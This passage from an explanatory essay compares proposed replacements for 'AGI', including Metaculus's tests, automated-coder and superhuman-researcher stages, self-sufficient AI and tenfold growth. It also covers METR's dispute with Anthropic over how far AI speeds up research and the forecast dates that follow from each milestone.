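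According to Mowshowitz, METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's own published estimates were also lower than METR's. It gave a figure of at least 1.5 in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 in a later document for a Haiku model. Anthropic had a reason to prefer low figures, because a figure of two would meet the first condition of its own threshold.

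Anthropic's August risk report came close to that figure. The public version put the speed-up below two, and Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

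METR (2026) had found the staff survey in Anthropic's February report unconvincing. It also objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The August report did estimate the acceleration, so the dispute became about its size. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July.

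## Milestones proposed in place of AGI

Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress includes a number, so METR and Anthropic can disagree about whether the company has crossed it while agreeing on what the threshold is. People arguing about AGI rarely share a definition. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that people should stop using the term "AGI" and name the specific change they mean.

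Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the term was new, every version of AGI was so far away that the differences between them didn't matter. They might never have mattered if AI had improved evenly from preschooler to PhD level, because it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But AI's abilities are uneven, and current systems have met some people's definitions while falling well short of others'. Toner points to serious claims that AGI arrived in April 2025, December 2025 or February 2026, while other serious people still think it is a decade or more away.

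Toner largely agrees with the usual defence that a vague word can still be useful, and gives love, justice and freedom as examples. "AI will become far more capable than it is now" is a clear enough prediction without an exact end point. Vagueness becomes a problem when a statement depends on where the boundary lies, such as "governments will need new laws once we have AGI". For the first kind of statement, Toner suggests "superintelligence", which is equally vague but far enough from current systems to indicate a direction. That may only postpone the problem, and one reader commented that people were already stretching the meaning of "superintelligence" too.

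For the second kind, Toner recommends naming the event and explaining why it would change things. Fully automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, AI as adaptable as people could cause massive job losses, and AI that no longer needed humans could dispense with them. These events could happen years apart, and each requires different preparation.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract

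Under Microsoft and OpenAI's early terms, a great deal of money depended on the arrival of AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached it. OpenAI could therefore cut off Microsoft's access by applying a definition based on "most economically valuable work", a phrase that is open to dispute.

The $100 billion profit figure, which press reports trace to a 2023 agreement, was easier to check but measured commercial success rather than AI capability. A company can make large profits from advertising with fairly ordinary AI, and competition can hold down profits even when a company's system is highly capable.

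In October 2025 the companies changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Verification would end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 either way. The companies announced no test for the panel to apply.

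Six months later, the companies replaced the panel with fixed dates, which give both of them more certainty than any of the three earlier arrangements did. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the clause is gone.

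### Metaculus's four tests

The forecasting website Metaculus took the opposite approach and wrote its definition as a list of tests. Its question asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI, a single system that can do all of the following:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the machine from a person.
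- Score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to in sentences where grammar alone doesn't settle it.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

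*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four milestones because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the machine fail. The Atari game may have proved harder. According to Blockchain News, in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted the Turing test and two others as done, with only the Atari game left. That is one observer's count, and people can still argue about which Turing tests are strict enough.

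The question was still open when Metaculus's forecasters put the median date at 3 September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. AI could already do far harder things than the exam and the pronoun puzzles require, and it could probably learn a long game too. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra reports that Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. But Pokémon waits for the player to choose a move, while *Montezuma's Revenge* needs well-timed jumps, so a slow model could fail it however well it plans. The date of "weakly general AI" may now depend mostly on when somebody connects a fast enough model to a game from 1984, a result that anyone could check but few people would have reason to care about.

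### Self-sufficiency, growth and the physics of 1911

In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a milestone based on its consequences, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". AI systems would reach it if they, together with the chips, robots, factories and power stations they depend on, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

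This milestone requires much more than intelligence. The AIs would have to repair power lines and buildings, mine quartz for silicon, make chips and find new materials when the old ones ran out. It also depends on deployment. Even if AI could run power stations, people might still be running all of them, and if those people died, there might be no robots in place to take over. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She thinks AI companies and chipmakers will probably automate their own operations soon after it becomes possible, and that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement about the future.

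Nobody can run the decisive experiment, but investigators could list every job that keeps the chips running and look for any that still need a person. Factories and mines could also try running for months with nobody on site. Cotra expects a period when the answer is unclear because a few people are still involved and nobody knows whether they are essential. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population of AIs might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

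"Transformative AI" is also defined by its consequences. The term originally meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The arrival of such AI is hard to date, even in retrospect. Suppose that the AI of 2026 could transform the economy in ten years if progress stopped, and the AI of 2028 could do it in one. The 2028 AI would cause the transition, although the 2026 AI would have been enough to bring it about more slowly.

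A growth rate is a more precise milestone. The world economy grows at about 3% a year, so growth ten times as fast would be about 30%, which would double output every 2.6 years instead of every 23. National accounts would show whether growth had reached that rate, but only afterwards, and it would take several years of data to rule out an ordinary boom. Toner prefers indicators such as energy use because some people who have studied the question closely think AI could transform the world without producing extraordinary economic statistics.

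The median Metaculus forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, well below the 30% threshold for transformative AI. In a separate question, the median forecast for the share of the US population in work five years after AGI is 40%, down from nearly 60% today. Only 35 and 28 people answered these questions, so the numbers are rough. If they are right, AGI could put about a third of US workers out of a job without counting as transformative.

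Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of originality. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be fairly easy to recognize because the system would have to produce Einstein's equations or equivalent ones, and physicists could check that they explain the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured long before 1911.

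Passing would be strong evidence that AI can make fundamental discoveries, provided that the training data contained no later physics and the testers' questions did not hint at the answer. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1912 than today's models train on, and a weak result might mean only that the system had too little training data. The standard is also extreme for a definition of human-level AI, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed. Passing once also would not show that the same system could manage a project or learn a new job.

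### From a coding speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replaces AGI with a series of stages. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about very fast AI progress. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the mathematical model behind its current forecasts, which it revises every few months.

| Stage | Condition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
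| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first stage, the automated coder, is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose a company writes 100 units of useful software with engineers and AI together, 20 with engineers alone and 25 with AI alone. It has an automated coder because AI alone produces more than engineers alone, even though dismissing the engineers would reduce its output by three-quarters. Cotra uses a similar condition, called parity, for a company's whole technical staff. In January, Cotra instead forecast the point at which losing the staff would slow the company by no more than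 a quarter, which in this example would require 75 units from AI alone. Cotra expects parity and this point to arrive at about the same time.

At first the project used METR's time horizons to predict when an automated coder would arrive. It had to guess how long a horizon an automated coder needs and whether each doubling of the horizon would come faster than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the project's model for having 33 parameters, and notes that the parameter for whether doublings speed up can by itself move the date from 2028 to 2049. The required horizon has also changed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut it from three years of human work to one. In the same update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved the median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

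In August the project switched its main method to coding uplift. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains a simple version that gives results similar to the full model's. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = *T* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is the current uplift, *U* is the uplift that an automated coder would bring, and *T* is the time it takes for uplift minus 1 to double. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and five months for *T*.

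The five-month figure came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Subtracting 1 gives a rise from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The second survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, so the forecasters dated the model as if it had arrived on trend. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose five months in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. The surveys covered different groups. The first result is a median from 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, and the second is a geometric mean.

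With these medians, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from mid-August 2026. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, near Kokotajlo's lower bound | 8.9 | April 2030 |
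| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The threshold matters least, because raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling. This low sensitivity to the threshold is the main advantage over time horizons, where the forecasters couldn't say whether any finite horizon would be enough. The present uplift matters most, and estimates of it still depend heavily on self-reports.

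The full model also lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more kinds of coding, and it includes the effects of more computing power and of AI's contribution to research. A reader of the August update quoted the resulting dates from the AI Futures Project's website: a 10% chance by November 2026, a median of October 2027, and a 90% chance by May 2031.

Another reader objected that uplift compares engineers who have AI with engineers who don't, while the definition also depends on what AI can do without engineers. At an uplift of 20, engineers alone produce 5% of what they produce with AI, so AI alone only has to produce more than that 5%. If AI can work unaided, it would probably pass that point long before uplift reached 20. But if one essential step still needs a person, AI alone produces nothing, and the company has no automated coder however high the uplift. A reply argued that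 AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair guide to how close AI is to doing all of the work. That is plausible as long as no single step takes much longer to automate than the others.

Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on uplift, time horizons and the leading AI company's revenue gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

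The newest forecasts came on 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate for Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concentrate on the second stage, the superhuman AI researcher. From METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled, and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, they conclude that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) They then use several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

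| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how automated its research is | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

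In the last method, the forecasters use the full model to simulate many possible futures with different parameters, then discard those in which AI wasn't speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November. Very few remain. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. The world may be in one of those few remaining futures, the model may be wrong in some way that affects all the simulated futures, or the 1.7 figure may be too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

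METR's own range for the overall pace was 1.3 to 3. If AI's share is 80%, AI's contribution was between 1.2 and 2.4. If the pace doubled and Anthropic's research compute doubled as well, AI's share would be roughly 44% and its contribution about 1.4. Most of the methods also rely on information from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm one another.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

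### Forecasts of different events

Forecasts of "AGI" made in late 2026 range from 2027 to 2040, but much of that range exists because the forecasts are about different events. Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, gives a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, will arrive before 2028. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

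| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do what people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | AI that passes the four tests | Median September 2027 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
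| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Metaculus | AI that passes a stricter set of tests | Median November 2030 |
| Cotra | AI that could survive without people | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The two Metaculus medians are more than three years apart, although they come from largely the same kind of forecaster. Most of the gap reflects the choice of tests, since the stricter question includes a robotics task, assembling a model car from instructions. Legg and Hassabis needn't disagree either, since AI that matches typical people should arrive before AI that has every ability any human has. Even Legg's 65% and Erdil's 2040 are compatible, because many years could pass between an AI that can do ordinary mental work and one that has taken over all work.

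Disagreements about the world are easier to find when one forecast event implies the other. An AI that matches top experts at virtually everything can also do what typical people do. Anyone who gives such an AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 must therefore give at least 65% to one that can do what typical people do. At the top of their range, Lifland and colleagues are at least as confident as Legg about Minimal AGI, even though their headline forecast is about something much harder.

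Erdil clearly disagrees with them, giving a similar event a lower probability even with an extra year for it to happen. Part of the difference could come from the condition about slowdowns. If a slowdown would rule the event out completely, the chance of a slowdown would have to be 43% to lower a no-slowdown forecast of 35% to 20% overall, and 69% to lower a forecast of 65% to the same level. These are high probabilities for a slowdown that would have to begin within about a year, so most of the disagreement is probably about how fast AI will improve.

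Shared definitions don't remove such disagreements. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same definitions, the same model and mostly the same data, yet readers of the August update noticed that their dates for top-expert-dominating AI had not moved closer together. One of the forecasters replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst". They had chosen different parameters and adjusted differently for what the model leaves out. Lifland, for example, expected shortages of training data to slow progress a little. Three months later, METR's report led all the authors to similar dates for the superhuman AI researcher.

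Arguments over the term AGI can also hide larger disagreements about future AI. In December 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. Cotra disagreed, because the model couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as run a profitable vending machine, but didn't think the point was worth much argument. Cotra suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find it absurd to expect self-sufficient AI within ten years. If so, they disagree with Cotra far more about the next decade than about the present.

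### Choosing a milestone

A useful milestone is one that people can check and see approaching, and that changes something important. None of the proposals does well on all three criteria.

| Milestone | Can people check it? | Is there a trend to watch? | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Yes, with four tests | Scores on each test, mostly near the maximum | Very little |
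| General relativity from 1911 knowledge | Yes, after a costly training run | None yet | Whether AI can make fundamental discoveries |
| Automated coder | Only with a company's help | Coding uplift | The speed of AI research |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Only with a company's help | Research taste, automation ratings | Whether AI research still needs people |
| Self-sufficient AI | Partly, by auditing the supply chain | Share of the supply chain that runs without people | Whether AI still needs people to survive |
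| Tenfold economic growth | Yes, but years late | Growth rates | Most of the economy |

Researchers could measure a trend on the 1911 test by running a series of easier versions. They might train one model on knowledge up to 1904 and see whether it discovers special relativity, and train others on knowledge from just before simpler discoveries. Progress toward self-sufficiency can be measured as the share of work that runs without people, but that share could rise from 10% to 99% and still give little warning of full self-sufficiency, because the last 1% might take a month or twenty years.

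Specific predictions can become ambiguous too. In January 2026 Cotra predicted ten things that AI might do by the end of the year, such as planning a wedding or solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By mid-August AI had clearly done two and probably a third. Five hadn't happened, and two were unclear, including writing a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference would publish. AI had proved more than a dozen open results by then, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough for a journal. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, but the wording also required good writing.

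Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but warned against assuming the same speedup for bigger events. Tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI, so AI will tend to reach checkable milestones before it makes comparable progress on everything else.

Of the six milestones, the automated coder has the best trend and would matter greatly, so it is the most worth making easier to check. A company could test for it without dismissing its engineers by giving the same set of software projects to engineers without AI, to AI without engineers, and to both together, then having reviewers compare the results without knowing who produced them. Chan and colleagues' list of indicators already includes an experiment of this kind. Repeating it every few months would show how close AI alone was to overtaking engineers alone, and would measure uplift without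 relying on people's estimates of their own.
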